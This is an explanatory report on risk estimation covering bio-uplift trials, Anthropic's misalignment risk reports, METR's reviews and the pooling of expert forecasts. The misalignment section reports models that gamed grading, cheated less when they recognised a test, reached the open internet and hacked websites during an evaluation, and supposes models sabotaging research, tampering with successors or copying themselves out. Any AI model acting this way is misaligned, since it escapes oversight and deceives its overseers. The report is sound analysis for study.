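A second argument for safety can lower the risk if it would still hold were the first to fail. CERN's safety case for microscopic black holes is an example. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) expected any such black hole to decay at once through Hawking radiation, which no experiment has directly detected. If black holes were stable after all, cosmic rays would have made them too, and electrically charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which still exist. Stable black holes without charge might pass through the Earth, but very dense stars would have trapped them, and those stars have also survived. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more analysis.

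In the flu example, suppose a second argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed. If its flaws are independent of the first argument's, both fail one time in 10,000, and the total risk falls from one in a million to about one in 100 million. But if both rely on the same assumption, and it has a 0.2% chance of being false, both fail about 0.2% of the time, and the risk falls only to about one in five million. A shared assumption creates the risk of a common-cause failure, which can remove most of the benefit of having a second argument. Kent raised this problem for RHIC, where the limits derived from astronomical observations relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical case for safety.

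Repeating a calculation can catch arithmetic errors, but a second team that starts from the same list of scenarios will also miss anything the list omits, such as a tsunami. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that the teams then criticise each other's work over several rounds. Where accident records are long enough, as they are for reactors, they provide a more independent check because they do not depend on the assessor's list.

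## Turning AI capability tests into risk estimates

AI models don't have an accident record as nuclear reactors do, so assessors start from what a model can do in a test. Turning a test result into a probability of harm takes several more steps, and tests provide evidence for only some of them.

### From a score to expected harm

Suppose testers set some novices a safe version of a harmful task. Half of them may use an AI model, and the other half only the internet. If 50% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the model has raised the success rate by 30 percentage points. To estimate how many deaths this implies, an assessor needs three more quantities:

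added deaths per year = G × T × n × H

G is the gain in the test, here 0.3. T is the share of that gain that would remain outside the test, so G × T is the change in a real attacker's chance of success. n is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, and H is the number of deaths if one of them succeeds. The formula assumes that the model does not increase the number of attempts. If it does, the assessor has to calculate expected deaths with and without the model and subtract.

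In this invented example, the assessor is unsure of each factor by a factor of ten.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, gain in the test | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| T, share that survives outside the test | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| n, attempts per year | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| H, deaths if an attempt succeeds | 300,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
| Added deaths per year | 2.7 | 300 | 27,000 |

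The lowest and highest totals are four orders of magnitude apart, but it is unlikely that all four factors are at their lowest, or all at their highest. Suppose the factors are independent, each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The widths then combine as √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 orders of magnitude, so the 90% range for the total runs from about 30 to 3,000 deaths per year. If the factors tend to be high or low together, the range is wider.

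A perfect test would remove the uncertainty about G and shrink the range from 100-fold to 54-fold (√3, or about 1.7, orders of magnitude). Most of the uncertainty comes from the other three factors, and a more precise score would not reduce it.

### What a test score measures

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined what eight AI companies had published about biological risk by mid-2025. Four had published nothing about testing for it, so outsiders could not estimate even the first factor for their models. Among the others, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

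Models had quickly approached the top score on most of these question sets. Some of the questions are poor measures of the ability to do real work. In one set, the model must find errors that the test's designers inserted into public laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. The Virology Capabilities Test is more demanding because it covers practical laboratory problems whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and leading models had passed that score too.

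Epoch AI considers a low score good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score ambiguous, because written questions do not test whether someone has the necessary manual skill or can get into a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Sceptics of AI-enabled biological attacks regard these physical obstacles as decisive. Epoch AI thinks the sceptics may overstate these obstacles, since virologists do not rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. It concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but did not rule it out.

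An uplift trial bears more directly on risk than a test of the model alone because it measures how people perform with the model's help. In its 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked participants to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model. The control group scored 25%, and participants with Opus 4 scored about 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set a fivefold uplift as the threshold for significant additional risk.

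Epoch AI objected that Anthropic had not explained where this line came from, and pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic had published neither the grading rubric nor the range of possible scores. If scores stopped at 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4 times, and no model could have reached the line however dangerous it was. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the danger, and Epoch AI thought that was largely justified. Anthropic also admitted that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", a relationship that the factor T represents.

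Even with a well-chosen line, a ratio is an awkward measure of danger because it depends heavily on the control group's success rate. A rise from 1% to 11% is an elevenfold uplift, while a rise from 50% to 60% is only 1.2-fold, yet both add ten successful people per hundred. Scores for written plans are also not probabilities of success, since a plan that gets 63% of the marks can still fail completely because of one missing step.

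### Estimating the rest of the chain

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, is the most complete published attempt to estimate the other factors. It covers one threat, an individual or very small group deliberately starting an epidemic, and leaves out states and other kinds of weapon. Righetti drew on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

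His model divides potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimated the share who could make a suitable virus, the share the authorities would stop, and the share who would try in a given year. He gave an attack a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people in his central estimate.

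He compared the present risk with the risk in a future where AI passes two tests. The first is a randomised trial in which AI help enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus of a specified complexity. In the second, a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If AI passed both tests and nobody added safeguards, he estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 per year. He valued the difference at about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

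The trial result would directly affect only part of this calculation, raising the share of science graduates who could make the virus from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumed that the share of them who try each year would double, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, and no laboratory trial can test that. His estimates imply that a lone attacker would release such a virus about once in 130 years without AI help and once in 20 years with it. No historical record is long enough to check the 130-year figure.

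The calculation is hard to reproduce. Multiplying the rounded inputs gives 0.17% per year without AI help, which is close to the published figure, but 2.4% with AI help, which is more than twice the published figure. A reversed label may explain part of the gap. The study lists 67% of biology doctorates and 33% of everyone else as people who would be "caught or stopped", although specialists seem more likely to escape notice. If these percentages are actually the shares who would avoid being caught or stopped, the result with AI help is 1.4%.

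Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, reviewed the study and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but they used the same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the model leaves nothing out.

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe, meaning more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They then estimated it again, assuming AI could match a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

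| Forecasters | Event | Yearly chance without the AI advance | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers, medians | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Institute's biology experts, median | Any human-caused biological catastrophe | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Institute's superforecasters, median | The same | 0.38% | 0.7% |

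The Institute's two groups nearly agreed about the present risk, but the experts expected AI to add 1.2 percentage points and the superforecasters 0.32. The survey covers attacks by states and organised groups as well as lone attackers, so its figures should be higher than Righetti's even if everyone agreed about the facts. The two studies are also not fully independent, because the Institute helped run a forecasting survey for Righetti.

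Righetti's 90% ranges are far wider than the differences between the medians. With AI help, the top of his range for the yearly probability is about 85 times the bottom. For expected deaths, the range is 1,200 to 305,000, and the top is about 250 times the bottom because the death toll is also uncertain. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, he put expected deaths at 50,000 per year, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000.

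The sevenfold increase is more reliable than either the estimate with AI or the one without it. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the resulting number of deaths are the same in both, so errors in them cancel, as in Gryphon's comparison of altered viruses with wild ones. But a regulator with a limit on absolute risk cannot use the ratio alone. If the limit were one such epidemic in 1,000 years, Righetti's central estimate would exceed it even without AI help, while the bottom of his range would be one-fifth of it.

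### Where the trials stand in 2026

Newer trials find that AI help has a large effect on computer-based tasks and a much smaller one in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based biology problems as novices without them (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline, but they did worse than the models did alone, so they were not using all the help available.

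*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did physical laboratory work. Righetti co-authored the paper, and the trial is close to the one his risk model requires. Participants with AI did about 1.42 times as well on a typical task as those without it, but the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial could not establish that AI helped.

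It could not rule out a large effect either. If someone has to complete five steps in a row and the same ratio applies to each, a 1.42-fold uplift multiplies the chance of finishing by nearly 6. At the ends of the range, the chance would fall to about a fifth of its original value or rise 120-fold. A 120-fold rise is possible only if the chance is below 1% to begin with, as it is for most novices. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved considerably since.

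Epoch AI points out that laboratory trials may exaggerate uplift by providing equipment that an attacker would have to find, or may understate it because participants have less time and determination than an attacker.

Trials with trained biologists show higher scores but not higher ratios. With Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a virology task as others who had only the internet. In April 2026 Anthropic published two more biology trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model and its tests. Biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those without it 0.37, a ratio of 1.7, and graders judged none of the plans fully workable. That ratio is lower than the 2.53 for Opus 4, a much weaker model, because specialists score higher without help, which limits how large the ratio can be. Someone comparing only the ratios across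 system cards would wrongly conclude that the models were becoming less useful to an attacker.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used two capability thresholds. The first concerns helping people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed this threshold, and treated it as if it had. A model crosses the second if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but it could probably make a well-resourced expert team faster and more likely to succeed.

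Much of this evidence came from small groups. One trial used five teams of three, and another compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Suppose a trial like the second graded each chemist pass or fail, and five of the seven with the model passed, compared with one of the three without it. The pass rate would be more than twice as high with the model, but even if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance one time in three. Anthropic later concluded, again mainly from tests with few experts, that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the second threshold.

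None of these results shows how many people would try, but the companies' own records provide some evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints in full a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A count of blocked requests is enough to show that n is not zero, but it is weak evidence of how many of those people had the means to continue, and it leaves out anyone who used another company's model.

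An estimate of the actual risk also needs a factor for safeguards, which Righetti's main figures leave out. Assessors can overestimate the protection safeguards give if they look only at how well a filter works when it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Even a filter that caught 99% of dangerous requests elsewhere would have caught none from contractors during that gap.

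Anthropic's June card does not multiply these factors into a probability. It describes the remaining risk from known weapons as "low but still not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. A reader can't tell whether "low" means one in 100 or one in a million per year.

### Risks from the model itself

Misalignment risk is the danger that a model itself acts in harmful ways that its developers did not intend. Unlike a misuse estimate, an estimate of this risk can't start from the number and motives of the people who might cause harm. A model with wide access to a company's computers might sabotage safety research, tamper with the training data of later models, or copy itself to outside machines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It rates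 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

The argument has the same form as a reactor assessment. Anthropic listed eight routes to catastrophe, of which sabotage and self-copying are examples. It then divided misalignment into kinds, according to whether the company already knows of it and whether it appears across many situations or only in special ones. For each kind,

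risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Adding the kinds gives the total for the eight routes, and Anthropic separately claims that its list is sufficient. Mowshowitz rejects that claim in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. He argues that the company chose the eight routes and then prepared for those same eight, so they are a poor sample of what might surprise it.

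Most of the factors have no numbers. The report supports them with claims that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and many of those claims rely on its first one, that the models lack strong covert capabilities. This means that a model probably could not plan and carry out serious sabotage without leaving signs that Anthropic's monitoring would catch. If so, the absence of such signs is good evidence of safety. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for several other claims also fails if this one is false.

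The monitoring may miss serious incidents. According to Mowshowitz, models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. A monitor that missed those incidents could also miss deliberate concealment, which would be harder to spot.

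Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its work was graded. When researchers described a task as an evaluation of such cheating, this version cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that passing the evaluation meant not cheating. A good result on such a test would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had warned in March that awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model.

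### METR's reviews

In October, METR published an outside review of the misalignment argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

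The difference in reasons affects how long the estimate stays valid. Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but the argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each new model. Someone who accepts METR's reasoning should expect the July rating to go out of date quickly, even if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic had already raised its rating once in six months.

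Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Because the reviewers relied on the company's own account of its evidence, their agreement is more a check on the reasoning than an independent measurement of the risk.

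METR also reviewed Anthropic's estimate of the risk from AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had extensive access to private data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

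Anthropic had set that threshold at the point where AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress, and thought its models had not reached it. In one of its internal tests, models diagnose research problems that the company's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The two organisations agreed about the risk but disagreed about the capability threshold, so a rule that used only one of the two would have hidden either the agreement or the dispute.

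### Low risk now and extinction within a decade

These ratings seem hard to reconcile with other statements by people who know the same companies. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that within a couple of years people may share the world with AI agents smarter than anyone alive, and that humanity might not survive the change, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). But he also judged current models to be low-risk.

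He can hold both views because they answer different questions.

| Source | Event | Systems | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report | Catastrophic harm that misaligned models cause or make likelier | Anthropic's models as of July 2026 | Not fixed | Low |
| Benton | Humanity does not survive | Future AI smarter than any person | From the next couple of years | No number |
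| Hubinger | Human extinction | Includes AI not yet built | Ten years | Above 10% |

The period an estimate covers can make a large difference on its own. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% per year. But people who expect extinction from AI mostly expect it from systems much more capable than today's. If the yearly risk doubled every year, a total of 10% would require only about 0.01% in the first year, or one in 10,000, and about 5% in the tenth. Someone could therefore call the present risk low and still put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%. The doubling is an illustrative assumption, and a sudden jump in capability would concentrate the risk even later.

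Anthropic also assessed only its own models, which makes its figure lower than one for the whole industry, but it counted disasters well short of extinction, which makes the figure higher. The periods overlap as well, because Anthropic's definition covers cases where a model secretly tampers with its successors in 2026 but causes no visible harm until years later.

Some disagreement remains even when people assess the same event and the same models. Anthropic called the misalignment risk in its report low, while Mowshowitz was inclined to call it medium. He also pointed out that neither word has a strict definition, so it's unclear whether the two ratings differ by a factor of two or a factor of a thousand.

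## Combining estimates that remain far apart

Two estimates can still differ by a factor of thousands or millions after assessors convert them to the same units, correct the arithmetic and add the missing accidents. At the two ends of the dispute over bird flu laboratories, for example, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rounded upper estimate is one pandemic per 1,000 laboratory-years, and Fouchier's estimate is 3 per 100 billion. An official who needs a single number must pool such estimates, and the result can depend more on the pooling rule than on anything the assessors argued about.

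### Averaging probabilities or odds

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, (p1 + p2) ÷ 2, also known as linear pooling. It gives one in 2,000, because the lower figure adds almost nothing to the sum.

The geometric mean, √(p1 × p2), is halfway between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale. Here it is about 1.7 in 10 million, nearly 2,900 times lower than the arithmetic mean.

The geometric means of the probabilities of all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. If one forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and another gives it 90%, the geometric mean is 30% for rain and also 30% for dry weather, which leaves 40% unaccounted for. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so 10% is 1 to 9 and 90% is 9 to 1. Their geometric mean is 1 to 1, or 50%. For rare events the correction is tiny, and it changes the pooled laboratory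 figure by only 0.05%.

Both means can also be weighted. If the first estimate gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the arithmetic pool is w × p1 + (1 − w) × p2, and the geometric pool is p1^w × p2^(1 − w).

| Rule | Weight on one in 1,000 | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Geometric mean, of probabilities or odds | 50% | 1.7 in 10 million |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
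| Weighted geometric mean | 1% | 3.6 in 100 billion |

An assessor can push either mean in the direction he prefers. If Fouchier's figure were a thousand times lower, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall about 32-fold. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimate. Raising the higher estimate tenfold raises the arithmetic mean tenfold but the geometric mean only about threefold.

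An error in one estimate can change the pooled figure, so it is better to correct the estimates before combining them. The earlier recalculation of Fouchier's chain gave about one in 1.5 million if 5% of exposures go unnoticed. Using that as the lower estimate leaves the arithmetic mean at one in 2,000 but raises the geometric mean about 150-fold, to one in 39,000.

### Rival models and noisy readings

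The arithmetic mean is the right rule when the estimates come from rival models and exactly one of them is correct. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that the higher laboratory estimate is right and a 99% chance that the lower one is. The overall chance of a pandemic is then

(0.01 × 1/1,000) + (0.99 × 3/100 billion) ≈ 1/100,000.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a reader who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% is correct. This average is the formula of Ord and colleagues again, with the higher estimate as the fallback.

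The geometric mean suits a different situation, in which both assessors estimate the same quantity and each misses by some random factor. If an assessor is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, averaging on a logarithmic scale tends to cancel the errors. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists cases in which the geometric mean of odds is exact. In one, both reports repeat the same evidence, and in another, they summarise two samples of equal size and the pool averages the results.

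No average is right when each assessor has evidence that the other lacks. Suppose both start with an estimate of one in 100, and each then finds independent evidence that lowers it to one in 1,000. Someone with all the evidence would estimate about one in 10,000, which is lower than any average of their two estimates.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that the geometric rule typically does better than the arithmetic mean on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. But the economist Ezra Karger points out in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that most evidence about forecasting comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. The two rules barely differ in that range. For forecasts of 20% and 60%, the geometric rule gives 38% and the arithmetic mean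 gives 40%. A slight advantage on such questions is therefore only weak evidence for using the geometric rule when it lowers a pandemic estimate 2,900-fold.

The size of the gap helps show which situation applies. Even if each assessor's estimate were very noisy, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, two estimates of the same quantity would differ by 7.5 orders or more only about once in ten million times. The laboratory estimates are therefore almost certainly not noisy readings of one quantity. They come from incompatible assumptions about whether safeguards fail together, which favours the arithmetic mean.

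Even with noisy readings, the geometric mean is too low for calculating expected harm. It estimates the middle of the plausible range, but expected harm depends on the average, which the highest plausible values raise. With two readings as noisy as those and no other information, the average rate is nearly four times the geometric mean.

Some analysts would rather not pool estimates at all. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. It imagines a die with a star on one side for certain and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and CSET would report both limits, which it calls belief and plausibility. An official who sees both at least knows how much is unknown. For the laboratories, though, the limits would be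 the two estimates the official started with.

### Where the weights come from

Once an official chooses the arithmetic mean, the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to the higher estimate. For the laboratories, the mean is that weight divided by 1,000.

An official can use the accident record to weight the estimates if the record is long enough. At a rate of r pandemics per laboratory-year, the chance of none in T laboratory-years is e^(−r × T). Suppose the official gives each estimate a 50% weight and then learns that seven comparable laboratories have worked for ten years without causing a pandemic. This was 93% likely on the higher estimate and almost certain on the lower one, so the weight of the higher estimate falls only to 48%. After 5,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, far more than any laboratory has recorded, its weight would be 0.7% and the pooled risk about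 one in 150,000.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their answers to test questions. Alongside the questions under study, each expert answers perhaps ten or twenty others from the same field, whose answers the organisers, but not the experts, already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

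Cooke's method scores the answers in two ways. Calibration measures how well the stated ranges match the true values. If an expert's 90% ranges miss 8 of 20 answers, the calibration score is very low, since a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about once in 2,400 tests. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight. The organisers then take a weighted arithmetic mean.

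The method works reasonably well on questions like those in the test. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke used most of the test questions in each of 33 studies to set the weights, and the rest to score the pooled answers. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies.

Test questions are much less helpful for judging estimates of events that have never happened. Questions about needle injuries or infection reports would show who understands ordinary laboratory accidents, but someone could answer them all correctly and still misjudge how often quarantine fails. Forecasts of extremely unlikely events can't be tested directly either. Karger points out that if experts forecast many one-in-a-billion events, probably none will occur, and nobody will learn whether the experts who said one in a million were wrong.

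Questions about rare events with known rates may offer a partial solution, because they could show who handles small probabilities well. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of death by lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the figure he remembered, roughly one in 50,000. However, skill at such questions may not carry over to pandemics.

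### Two earthquake studies and the procedure that followed

In the 1980s, two groups calculated how often strong shaking would hit nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Large earthquakes are rare there and most faults are hidden, so both groups relied heavily on expert judgment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, questioned 11 specialists about where and how often earthquakes occur and another five about how strongly the ground would shake. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, used six teams of earth scientists who shared data and met in workshops. At many sites, Livermore's mean rate of strong shaking was around ten times EPRI's, though the medians were much closer.

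Much of the difference came from one of Livermore's five shaking experts, who favoured a model that predicted far stronger ground motion than the others did. In a simplified example, if four experts say one in 100,000 and a fifth says one in 1,000, the median is one in 100,000, but the arithmetic mean is about one in 4,800, or 21 times higher. That mean is correct if the fifth expert has a one in five chance of being right, but far too high if he would abandon his model after hearing his colleagues' objections. No formula can determine which is true, but an interviewer can ask him. When Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, its estimates moved substantially towards EPRI's.

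The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to prevent a repeat. Its chair, Robert Budnitz, had served on the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study. The committee concluded in its 1997 report that the main pitfalls in seismic hazard studies were procedural rather than technical.

The SSHAC procedure separates proponents, who each defend one model, from evaluators, who must consider every credible model, including those they dislike. In the most thorough version, evaluators agree on a common set of data and listen to proponents challenge one another at workshops. They then weight each model and defend the weights to their colleagues. Independent reviewers watch the whole process. The final range should reflect what the wider technical community would think if everyone had studied the same evidence. Simpler questions need less work,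 so SSHAC defined four levels of effort. At the lowest, a small team reviews the literature.

In 2012 the same three organisations published a joint model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, replacing the two from the 1980s. Regulators no longer had to choose between rival answers, although the record of strong earthquakes is too short to show that the joint answer is right. In the dispute over influenza research, Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby had all written as proponents of their own estimates. Under SSHAC's rules, someone else would have had to hear both sides and assign a weight to each of Fouchier's eight factors.

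### Whether argument closes the gap

The procedure depends on experts changing their minds when they examine the evidence together. Two projects tested this with people who disagree about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. They first made private forecasts, then debated in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their figures. Teammates voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so participants also predicted one another's forecasts of long-term risks and earned bonuses for accuracy.

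The institute followed this with a smaller project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They recruited 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were highly concerned. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates most if they happened by 2030.

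| Project and event by 2100 | Less worried group, before and after | More worried group, before and after | Ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: human extinction caused by AI | 0.5%, 0.38% | 6%, 3% | 12, 8 |
| Follow-up: existential catastrophe caused by AI | 0.10%, 0.12% | 25%, 20% | 250, 170 |

In the tournament, the gap halved in percentage points but remained close to an order of magnitude. Karger warned against reading much into that change, since news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts. In the follow-up, many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

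The choice of pooling rule was no less important after the follow-up. The arithmetic mean of its two final medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Neither figure represents expert opinion in general, because both give equal weight to two camps that the organisers chose for their strong disagreement. Giving the sceptics more weight would lower both figures.

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the cause of the disagreement. It probably wasn't misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Differences over the near future explained little. One of the best cruxes, meaning questions whose answers could narrow the gap, was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they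 thought the finding had only about a 1% chance of happening. On average, the participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close about 5% of the gap.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, to a wider set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing.

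In the tournament, the gap between experts and superforecasters also narrowed over longer forecast periods. According to Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, the experts' estimate of the risk of AI extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. An official who pools these forecasters' estimates will therefore face a much wider gap for the next few years than for the century.

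The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. General outlook seems to matter in the tournament too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which evidence specific to AI would not explain.

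Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, propose that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they don't expect to be embarrassed by feedback on their accuracy. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. That is consistent with their explanation, but people who sincerely expected the danger to come from later systems would make the same forecasts. The format may also have contributed to the disagreement. Several participants complained about slow written exchanges, and one described a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

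Some of the difference between estimates may come from how the question is asked rather than from beliefs about AI. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When it then showed the same people eight to ten rare events with known probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Many may not have had a clear idea of what 2% meant. But when the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest figure still on it, so the second answer may be no more meaningful than the first. Karger said the institute had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, an official should ask every assessor for a figure in the same format before pooling the estimates.

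### Whose forecasts have been accurate

Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts about extinction can't be scored yet, but some of their shorter-term forecasts can. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk.

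Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The institute compared their forecasts with the results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

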